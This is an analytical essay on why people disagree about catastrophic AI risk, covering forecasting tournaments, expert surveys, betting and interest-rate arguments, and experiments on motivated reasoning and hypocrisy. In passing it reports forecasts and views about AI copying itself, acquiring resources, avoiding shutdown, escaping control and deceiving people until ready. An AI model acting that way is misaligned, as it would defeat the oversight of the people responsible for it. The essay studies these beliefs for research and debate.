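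For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the forecasts of existential catastrophe, a collapse counted as permanent if it lasted at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
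| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected powerful AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

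Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

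Each group would learn most from seeing its own kind of expert change their minds. Sceptics would shift their forecasts if other superforecasters became worried, and concerned participants would shift theirs if well-known safety researchers became less worried. If those researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change at all.

Some sceptics answered the conditional question without being asked. One wrote that for his group "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, since both were far too high. The median sceptic's forecast for AI killing that many people was 1 per cent. By the second sceptic's reasoning, the two groups should want much the same policy even though their forecasts differ by a factor of 32. He would already agree with an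 accuser who told him that he would never board such a plane.

Only a few people volunteered these remarks, so they don't show what the other sceptics would accept. The forecasts are also more than three years old, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general.

The study found a different possible double standard, over evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that this might be special pleading if the concerned participants trusted such arguments only about AI. If they reason this way about most subjects, they may be wrong, but they are consistent. Sceptics might also be guilty of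 special pleading if they distrust such arguments about AI but rely on them elsewhere.

Track records don't yet show whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from the tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy over three years is weak evidence about a forecast for 2100.

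### The expert panel and Field's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth round, reported in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80 per cent of eight-hour software tasks by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median year than experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. So although most of the sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters, low estimates of the danger can't be explained simply by superforecasters expecting slow progress.

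The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, in which forecasters were asked for the chance of an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. They were also asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The second question is about what governments will tolerate, which could be very different from what the forecasters would tolerate.

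Experts on the panel are also unsure of their own figures. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from individual experts' uncertainty. Experts who are that uncertain should find it easy to take the conditional question seriously, because the other side's figure may lie within the range they already consider possible.

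*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in AI, about a tenth of those contacted. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that might escape control and would come to protect itself.

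In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve some research.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21 per cent of participants had a good or fairly good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who finds the danger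 implausible has little reason to read about it. Giving participants a short passage about AI risk hardly changed their views.

### What nobody seems to have measured

These studies suggest that the two sides' predictions differ greatly, but none appears to have measured risk tolerance separately from probability. The closest question in Field's survey was when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Someone who wants it soon might think it safe, expect great benefits or tolerate more risk, so the answer depends on all three terms of the acceptance rule.

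*Why They Disagree* (2025) used software to map the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. This finding fits the other evidence, but guests who spent an hour predicting what AI will do may never have said how much risk they would accept.

Forecasts vary enough to explain much of the disagreement over AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0 per cent, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, for Yudkowsky. If LeCun really means zero, we can't infer his tolerance of risk from his support for AI, because his expected loss is zero however bad the catastrophe would be.

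In a better survey, researchers would ask people how likely they think an AI disaster is, then the highest probability at which they would still go ahead with AI, given a fixed list of benefits. If sceptics and worriers named similar limits, the odds charge would fail against most sceptics. If sceptics named much higher limits, researchers could ask whether they would accept flights and operations at the same odds, to find out who was treating AI differently.

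### "Then why aren't you short the market?"

Critics apply a similar test to people who worry about AI, saying they should bet on their stated probabilities if they believe them. The economist Tyler Cowen has made this challenge repeatedly on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He asks whether they have shorted the market, or bet that share prices will fall. When they haven't, he suspects they don't really expect things to turn out so badly.

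The usual reply is that a bet on extinction can't be collected, because the winner would be dead. Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that prices should fall as signs of danger appear, leaving time to take the profits and spend them, for example on reducing suffering in Somalia. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he named a particular bet, spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. These give the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price below today's, so they are cheap and pay off only if the market falls far enough.

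Whether someone worried about AI should buy put options depends on more than her fear of extinction. Suppose $10,000 buys puts that pay $200,000 if the market crashes within a year and nothing otherwise. (Real puts pay more the further prices fall.) She breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 5 per cent, and suppose other investors estimate it at 5 per cent. She puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash that left her time to collect.

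- If she agrees with other investors about ordinary crashes, her total chance of a payout is 5.5 per cent. The puts are worth $11,000 to her, and she should buy them.
- If she expects an AI boom to cut the chance of an ordinary crash to 4 per cent, her total is 4.5 per cent. The puts are worth $9,000, and she should keep her money.

She is equally afraid of AI in both cases, so her failure to buy puts is poor evidence that she isn't afraid. Fire insurance is worth buying at a small average loss because the owner of a burnt house needs the money. Cowen might say the same of puts, but a payout is worth less to somebody who expects to die within months.

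The science writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen was answering, had said that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Shorting would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, makes the same case from experience. The investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly to bet on growth, such as "buy Nvidia". He points out that worriers and optimists both expect very powerful AI, so for an investor the opposite of the worriers' view is that AI is a bubble. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* lists two common answers to the challenge, one being that the person has bought Nvidia shares and the other that nobody can trade on something so unforeseeable.

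Cowen gives people little credit for owning shares, because shares normally pay a decent return even if the owner's theory is wrong. He is right about an ordinary index fund. But Yglesias also knows worriers who recommend out-of-the-money calls, which pay only if the market rises a lot and otherwise expire worthless. Buying those is as real a commitment as buying puts, but it is a bet on powerful AI that an optimist would make too, so it doesn't show that the buyer thinks AI is dangerous. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view doesn't stand out more clearly from optimism.

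Some people worried about AI told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because advanced AI would deceive everyone until it was ready. He replied that this meant predicting that no future evidence would persuade even a few more investors, which he took as a sign of a weak argument. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects no warning at all. It works less well against someone who expects warnings but doubts they will lower share prices, since an investor can believe a warning and still keep his shares in case he survives.

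### Interest rates and savings

A worrier who wins a bet on AI catastrophe may not be alive to collect, so the sceptic can instead pay her $1,000 now, and she pays back a larger sum at an agreed date if both are still alive. But to be sure she can repay, she has to leave the money unspent, so she gains nothing from having it. The bet is really a loan, which she could also get from a bank.

If enough people expected either extinction or sudden riches, they would want to borrow more and save less, so interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in the forum post *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and then in the working paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Real interest rates (rates after inflation) on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote the post, so they concluded that either AI that transforms the economy was a long way off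 or the markets were badly wrong.

Government bonds may seem an odd place to look for beliefs about AI. But as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, anyone who expects to be much richer later values an extra dollar less then than now, whatever the source of the wealth. A standard formula puts the pieces together:

r ≈ ρ + m + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and θ is how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, r is 3 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent would raise it to 11 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, or roughly 10 per cent over a decade, would raise it only from 3 to 4 per cent.

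Low rates are therefore much better evidence against an economic explosion than against a moderate risk of extinction, and they count against optimists at least as much as against worriers. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions even the link with growth, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI brings treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them.

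A critic also can't tell from interest rates whether a particular person who worries about extinction believes her own odds, because rates depend on what millions of savers and borrowers do. The critic would have to look at her own savings. If she puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent a year, she should think humanity has about a 74 per cent chance of surviving the next 30 years. She might save a little less than her neighbours, but it would be foolish to stop, and people already save for a retirement they may not live to see.

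Some people who worry about AI may even have reason to save more. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* describes a race in which people cut their spending now to be richer when the technology arrives. Saving can also make sense for someone who thinks she will probably die, since her money matters only if she survives.

That last defence has limits. A man who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, and still pays the maximum into a pension he can't touch for thirty, is giving up a lot of spending now for at most a one in ten chance of enjoying the money later. A critic can fairly ask what odds would make him stop, and if he names a figure below 90 per cent, he has to explain why he is still paying in.

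## Judging whether an inconsistency shows motivated reasoning

An inconsistency is evidence of motivated reasoning only if it is more likely in people who are reasoning towards a conclusion they want than in people who aren't. For example, a man who expects extinction within ten years but keeps paying into a thirty-year pension may be avoiding what he says he believes, or he may not think about the money that comes out of his salary every month.

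### How far one inconsistency should move an observer

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a critic of AI risk is motivated. She then catches him in an inconsistency that she would expect to find in 80 per cent of motivated critics and 40 per cent of the others. Out of 100 such critics, 30 are motivated, and 24 of those are inconsistent. The other 70 are not motivated, but 28 of them are inconsistent too. The chance that an inconsistent critic is motivated is therefore:

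(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46 per cent

So the critic is still slightly more likely to be unmotivated, even though motivated critics are twice as likely to be inconsistent. (These percentages are invented.) Observers who agree about the inconsistency can still disagree about his motives, because the result also depends on how likely they thought he was to be motivated before they saw it. An opponent who began at 60 per cent would end at 75, and a friend who began at 10 would end at 18.

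If nearly everyone is inconsistent about risk, a critic's inconsistency is almost worthless as evidence of motivated reasoning. Suppose 95 per cent of motivated critics and 90 per cent of other critics are inconsistent. An observer who initially put the probability that a critic is motivated at 30 per cent would raise it only to 31 per cent after finding an inconsistency. It is unclear how common such inconsistencies are, but familiar cases, such as smokers who are afraid of flying, suggest that the rate may be high.

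An inconsistency is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning if the accuser searched many topics to find it. Suppose that on any one topic, 20 per cent of motivated critics and 10 per cent of other critics are inconsistent. If the accuser picks one topic in advance and finds an inconsistency, she can raise her probability that the critic is motivated from 30 to 46 per cent, as before. But if she searches up to 20 unrelated topics, she will find at least one inconsistency in about 99 per cent of motivated critics and 88 per cent of the rest, so finding one should raise her probability only to about 32 per cent. People who have written a lot in public are easy to catch this way.

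An observer who treats inconsistency as evidence that a critic's reasoning is motivated must also treat consistency as evidence that it isn't. With the original numbers, if she had checked and found no inconsistency, her probability that his reasoning was motivated should have fallen from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Accusers rarely report checks that found no inconsistency.

### How people reason towards a conclusion they want

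The psychologist Ziva Kunda's classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes a motive to be accurate from a motive to arrive at a particular conclusion. Both motives affect how people search their memories and how they form and evaluate beliefs. People who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. But they can reach that conclusion only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

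Two hypothetical managers have to decide whether an AI system is safe to release. One wants the right answer and chooses the test she trusts most. The other wants to release the system, so he thinks of the earlier systems that caused no trouble and chooses a test that this one will probably pass. He isn't lying, and he can give reasons for everything he did.

Plausible reasons don't clear someone of the charge of motivated reasoning, since a motivated person will have them too. Wishful thinking is also easier when the evidence is thin. Passengers can't convince themselves that their plane has landed while it is still in the air, but the chance of extinction from AI is uncertain enough for people to defend almost any figure, high or low.

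Motivated reasoners commonly raise the standard of proof only for conclusions they don't want. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief. Heraclitus tells ranchers that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow he took isn't the cow they owned. Yet he deposits the proceeds in a bank and expects the banker to treat him as the same person when he withdraws them. Alexander objects to Heraclitus using the philosophy only when he gains by it, not to the philosophy itself. Heraclitus could apply it to everything and give up property, or treat it as an interesting truth and leave other people's cows alone.

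Alexander's scientific example is a "Science Czar" who judges studies of the minimum wage. When a study favours the minimum wage, he asks for stronger statistics, then for a randomised trial, then for proof that nobody has hidden contrary results. When someone finds a weak trend against the minimum wage in six restaurants in Ohio, he declares the matter settled. Each of his requests is reasonable on its own, so an observer can detect his bias only by comparing how he treats evidence on both sides.

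Both charges about AI can allege this pattern. The odds charge would be that a sceptic demands hard data before he will worry about AI, but accepts an engineer's judgement as a reason to ground an aircraft. The neglect charge would be that someone who worries about AI asks for a detailed route from global warming to the collapse of civilisation, but accepts a sketchier route from AI to extinction.

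Alexander's own use of the idea shows how easily an accuser can go too far. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had argued against humanitarian air strikes because malaria prevention saves more lives per dollar. Alexander called this an isolated demand for rigor, supposing that Yglesias would never ask public television to pass the same test. This is a subjunctive tu quoque, and Alexander offered no quotation to support it. He was probably right, but he could have settled the matter by asking Yglesias.

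### When prior beliefs explain the difference

People with different beliefs can reasonably judge the same evidence differently. Suppose a laboratory reports that a new AI system is dangerous. Ann already thought this 90 per cent likely and Ben thought it 10 per cent likely. Both think there is an 80 per cent chance that the laboratory is competent. A competent laboratory would be right nine times out of ten, and an incompetent one half the time. Bayes's rule then gives:

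| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is dangerous, before the report | 90% | 10% |
| The same, after the report | 98% | 34% |
| Chance that the laboratory is competent, before the report | 80% | 80% |
| The same, after the report | 87% | 59% |

Ann now thinks better of the laboratory and Ben thinks worse of it. If it had reported that the system was safe, Ann would think worse of it and Ben better. Neither wanted a particular answer. Each trusts the laboratory less when its result surprises them, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a bad laboratory. To an outsider, though, each seems to praise the laboratory when it agrees with them and attack it when it doesn't.

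Many experiments on motivated reasoning are hard to interpret. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two standard designs for changing other things besides the participant's motives. In one, researchers describe identical methods but give some participants a conclusion that suits their politics and others a conclusion that doesn't. An unwelcome conclusion is usually a surprising one too. In the other, researchers attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly source, but people may have honest reasons to trust one source more than another.

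James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate change in 2019. Someone who rejects a report on global warming may be protecting a belief they want to keep, or they may want the truth but trust different sources, perhaps wrongly. Either could lead them to reject the report, so you can't tell from the rejection alone which explanation is right.

Ben did at least move towards the laboratory's conclusion. If he had become more confident that the system was safe, his prior belief would not explain the change, unless he thought the laboratory was wrong more often than right.

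### Experiments that separate motive from prior belief

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) gave people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing about the source. Participants first answered a numerical question with a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. For one question, they learned that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million when Barack Obama became president, and guessed the rate at the end of his presidency. Each participant then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and the participant estimated how likely the message was to be true.

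Someone who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely has no reason to trust one message more than the other. But a person who wants the murder rate to have risen will be tempted to trust "higher". Because each message is relative to the participant's own guess, differences in prior belief do not explain why participants trust one message more.

In June 2018, Thaler ran an experiment with about 1,000 Americans, who could earn more by giving accurate answers. On nine political topics, including climate change, they rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later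 with new participants and got the same main results.

On the political topics, participants even trusted the false messages more than the true ones. Thaler argues that motivated reasoning had already pushed their guesses away from the truth, so the false messages, which pushed them further in that direction, were the ones they wanted to hear.

This is strong evidence that motivated reasoning exists. But 9 points is a moderate effect, and we can infer little about any one person from an average over hundreds.

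Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people saw real political information. The order should not affect an unbiased reasoner's final belief. In their first study, 1,500 Americans evaluated six state ballot proposals. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposal before they read a reason for or against it, and others learned this afterwards. If people dismiss reasons that count against their own party, the endorsement should have more influence when it comes first, but it did not. Participants followed their party's endorsements and rated congenial reasons as more persuasive, as in older studies, but an unbiased person who trusted her party would do the same.

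In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Knowing their side in advance had apparently changed how they read the information.

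The lack of a party effect does not necessarily contradict Thaler. Little and Nunnari deliberately chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, and partisans may care less about these than about crime or climate change. Their test would also miss a motive that had shaped people's opinions before the experiment began.

The effect of arguing is the more worrying result for disputes about AI. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. The same concern applies to people who debate AI risk in public, on either side, and to anyone building a case that an opponent is biased.

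Accusers sometimes add that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. *Bayesian or biased?* found little support for this in politics. Participants who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, tended to end up closer to what an unbiased reasoner would believe. Intelligence is therefore no reason to suspect an AI researcher of rationalising, though it doesn't rule it out.

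A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment on motivated reasoning about catastrophic risk from AI. The nearest study, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, reports two experiments in which German citizens' attitudes to AI caused motivated reasoning about its use in three policy areas. That makes a similar effect plausible for catastrophic risk, but being for or against AI in public services is very different from believing that it could kill everyone.

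Thaler's method would work here because it suits almost any factual question with a numerical answer. Researchers could ask people to guess what share of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment in AI Impacts' latest survey, and then tell them that the true share was higher or lower than their guess. If sceptics trusted "lower" more and worriers trusted "higher" more, both groups would show motivated reasoning. The method can't be used on the chance of extinction itself, since nobody knows the right answer to compare guesses with.

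### Signs that point to a motive

Outside the laboratory, an observer has to rely on patterns that an honest difference in prior beliefs would be less likely to produce:

- **The standard changes when only the conclusion changes.** Someone rejects AI Impacts' survey because most of those invited didn't reply, then cites a more reassuring survey with a response rate just as low. It is reasonable to look harder for flaws in a surprising result, as Ben might. But once he knows that both surveys have the same flaw, it should count against both.
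- **The reasons shift when someone answers them, and the confidence doesn't.** A person can have several good reasons and lose one without changing sides. But if it was a real reason, losing it should make him at least a little less sure.
- **The errors all favour one interest.** If a person's mistakes were unrelated and equally likely to go either way, six in a row would all favour his interest only once in 64 times. Mistakes often have a common cause, though. An engineer who is too optimistic about technology in general will make many errors that happen to suit her employer.

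Experiments suggest that the first pattern is common. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes a study that gave people two versions of a flawed argument. The versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. The researchers took this as proof of bias, but Tappin and colleagues' objection applies, since people may give an argument some credit for reaching a conclusion they already think is true.

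A difference in how people describe plain numbers is harder to explain away. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) asked people to judge small falls in unemployment and inflation, and the question mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. People rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale when the question mentioned the party they opposed. Some may have thought the question was about who deserved the credit. Even so, if ordinary people shift their standards this readily, a single inconsistency is weak evidence that a particular critic is more prone to doing so than anyone else.

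An observer also has to find the inconsistency in one person's arguments. When Tyler Cowen challenged people who worry about AI to bet on it, some said that the bet could never pay out and others that the world would end without warning. Any large group will include people with different replies, so this variety doesn't show that any one person was shifting reasons. Similarly, some sceptics deny that AI will ever be very powerful and others expect it to be powerful and safe, but only someone who says both is inconsistent.

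### Interests on each side

Almost everyone prominent in this debate has something to gain from being right, so an interest alone doesn't distinguish people who engage in motivated reasoning from those who don't. The accuser has to say which conclusion the person's interest favours and check whether the person's errors tend to support it.

AI developers have a strong commercial interest in concluding that they should keep building. It is less clear what they gain from estimating a high chance of catastrophe. A high figure could frighten customers and invite regulation, or it could advertise how powerful the product is. An accuser who would have called a low figure self-serving can't treat a high one as a sign of the same motive. The decision to keep building is a better place to look for motivated reasoning, because the financial incentive favors only one answer. Suppose a company's new model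 fails a safety test that the company set, and the company then concludes that the test was badly designed. That may be true, but if the company never looks for flaws in the tests its models pass, how closely it scrutinizes a test depends on the result.

Safety advocates have jobs, grants and audiences that would shrink if the danger turned out to be small. They may also have friends who share their view and whom they could lose as soon as they changed their minds, while being wrong about a distant catastrophe has no immediate consequences for them. Some advocates worried about AI before anybody paid them to, so a salary can't explain why they started, though it may help to explain why they haven't reconsidered. Eliezer Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology erred towards disaster, as we would expect from a motive of this kind, but it is only one error. A critic of William MacAskill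 would need to compare his passage on extreme warming with what he accepts about AI. If he asks for a direct route to collapse in one case but not the other, Émile Torres can accuse him of something worse than carelessness.

Critics of AI risk have interests as well. Some have built reputations on saying AI is overhyped, and researchers who study bias or privacy compete with safety researchers for money and ministers' time. The Noema article has four authors, one of whom is a vice president at Google, which sells AI. But the article does well on the test of standards, because it applies its argument about finite attention to asteroids as well as AI. The Science and Culture article does worse on this test, because its view of nuclear war changes with the point it is making. Gary Marcus defended Jacob Coxon against personal attacks while rejecting his extinction scenario, which group loyalty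 would not predict.

*Why They Disagree* records people on both sides alleging motives other than money. Some people who were worried about AI said that researchers and institutions deny the danger because it is too unsettling. One speaker on the other side argued that talk of extinction reflects the status anxiety of men who are used to being the cleverest person in the room and feel threatened by a cleverer machine. But the same anxiety could just as easily lead such a man to deny that a machine will ever outthink him. Because the motive would explain either belief, it is no evidence for why he holds the one he does.

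A comment on the forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* attributes motivated reasoning to sceptics, quoting a joking description of the bias as what keeps political opponents from "converting to your obviously superior beliefs". Anyone who does treat disagreement itself as a symptom of motivated reasoning will find it in every opponent. Unfamiliarity with safety research, which Severin Field suggested, is a more ordinary explanation for some of the scepticism.

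### What a finding of motive permits

If the signs are strong and a listener concludes that an adviser's reasoning is motivated, she should rely less on his word, but his motivation doesn't make the opposite of what he says true. Suppose she thinks an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and asks an adviser which it is. An unbiased adviser calls 90 per cent of safe systems safe, and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. An adviser who wants the system released calls 99 per cent of safe systems safe, and 80 per cent of dangerous ones.

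| | If he says "safe", the chance that it is safe | If he says "dangerous", the chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased adviser | 82% | 89% |
| Adviser who wants it released | 55% | 95% |

The motivated adviser's reassurance barely moves her estimate from 50 per cent, and she would be wrong to conclude from it that the system is dangerous. But if he admits that the system is dangerous, she should believe him even more readily than the unbiased adviser, because he would rarely say so without a good reason. This applies to an AI executive's warning only if the warning goes against his interests. If it also helps him raise money, it deserves less weight.

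A reader should also be wary of the evidence a writer has chosen. If ten studies bear on a question, the writer might accurately describe only the four that suit him. Checking those four won't reveal the other six, so the reader needs to look at what the writer's opponents cite. Looking for omitted evidence is the practical use of Aikin's point that inconsistency can be evidence about the quality of an argument.

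When a reader can check an argument herself, she doesn't have to trust the person making it. If a safety campaigner calculates how a small annual risk adds up over 50 years, his salary has no effect on the arithmetic. If a developer points out that a survey question was badly worded, she can read the question. She may want to check more carefully because of who is speaking, and she can still reject the annual figure if it rests only on the campaigner's judgement. Most arguments about AI risk combine steps she can check with steps that rest on the speaker's judgement, so evidence of a motive may justify doubting one premise without weakening the others.

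## Raising a charge, answering one, and what audiences make of it

A charge of inconsistency can damage a speaker's case whether or not it bears on her argument. Several research groups have measured the damage in experiments on everyday quarrels, climate advice, cheating and foreign policy. None of the experiments covered AI risk, so the results are only a rough guide to what happens when somebody calls an AI researcher or a sceptic a hypocrite.

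### How listeners react

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam spent 13 years asking people with no training in argument how reasonable they found 24 fallacies, a project summarised by van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2014). In the first experiment, described in *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils read 48 short dialogues in which one speaker made a claim and another replied. The pupils rated each reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one tu quoque, a person advises their partner to eat less chocolate, and the partner replies that the adviser's own tummy is getting bigger and bigger.

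| Type of reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound argument | 5.29 |
| Tu quoque | 4.45 |
| Attack on the speaker's motives | 3.90 |
| Attack on the speaker's knowledge, intelligence or honesty | 2.91 |

The pupils found tu quoque the least objectionable personal attack and rated it slightly reasonable overall, though it averaged only 3.66 in scientific discussions. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) reports the same pattern in five further studies. It also reports that, in the first experiment, the difference between a sound reply and a direct attack explained 47 per cent of the variation in each pupil's ratings, while the difference between a sound reply and a tu quoque explained only 9 per cent.

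To check whether the pupils were simply marking down rudeness, the researchers asked 24 other pupils to explain their ratings. Of the explanations they could classify, 86 per cent concerned the quality of the argument and 11 per cent manners. The researchers also told pupils to assume both speakers were telling the truth, so the ratings apply to accurate charges. If the results carry over to AI, the same accurate charge should sound fairer in a television debate than at a scientific conference.

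Climate researchers have found that charges about an advocate's conduct can damage both his credibility and support for the policies he recommends. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who advises the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged 0.55 if he used little energy at home and 0.00 if he used a lot. They repeated the test with 3,646 people in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (2019) and got 0.51 and 0.07. High energy use also reduced support for the policy he recommended by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies tested. Support for renewable energy, the most popular of the six, hardly changed.

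The fall in credibility is large, but part of it comes from the scale itself, because one of its six statements was about whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice. The effect on policy is much smaller, and it is a better measure of how much a charge affects beyond people's view of the speaker.

In Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), Attari said that climate researchers, including the study's three authors, needed to cut their own emissions. Behavioral Scientist's later essay *No One’s Perfect* called similar advice incomplete and noted that people had reacted more to a researcher's energy use at home than to his flights, although flights make up much more of a researcher's footprint. Listeners may therefore punish the inconsistency that looks worst, even when another does more harm.

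Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation for such reactions in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* They argue that condemning something implies that you don't do it yourself, and that people dislike hypocrites for giving this false impression. In their first study, 619 people read about misdeeds such as cheating in a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only when they didn't know about her own behavior.

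In the third study, 451 people rated characters who did something wrong in private, such as downloading music illegally. Characters who had said nothing about it scored 45 on average, those who had denied doing it scored 36 and those who had condemned it scored 32. (A replication with 338 people found the same order, but the gap between liars and hypocrites was too small to be statistically significant. The replication had too few participants to detect a gap of the original size reliably.)

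"Honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted sometimes doing it, were judged no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing. But admitting to a different, equally serious fault earned no forgiveness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. An AI executive who openly says he is building a product that could be catastrophic resembles an honest hypocrite, so his admission may protect his reputation without making anyone safer.

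Chow and Levin (2024), in *The diplomacy of Whataboutism and US foreign policy attitudes*, tested whataboutism by giving 2,452 American adults two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly put $60 million into a French election, and in the other it had mistreated refugees. In both, the United States criticised the government and promised to punish it. The government then refused to comment, denied the accusation or replied that America had done wrong too, a claim the story said independent fact-checkers had confirmed.

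Compared with no comment, whataboutism lowered approval of the American criticism by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by 10. Citing a similar American misdeed from decades earlier had less effect (13 and 9 points). Citing an unrelated misdeed, the torture of terrorism suspects, lowered approval by 7 points and did not significantly change support for sanctions. The effect was much the same whether the reply came from Germany or Russia. In a second experiment, with 3,200 people, American officials dismissed the reply as a distraction, admitted the fault or justified what their country had done, but these responses often failed to reduce the damage.

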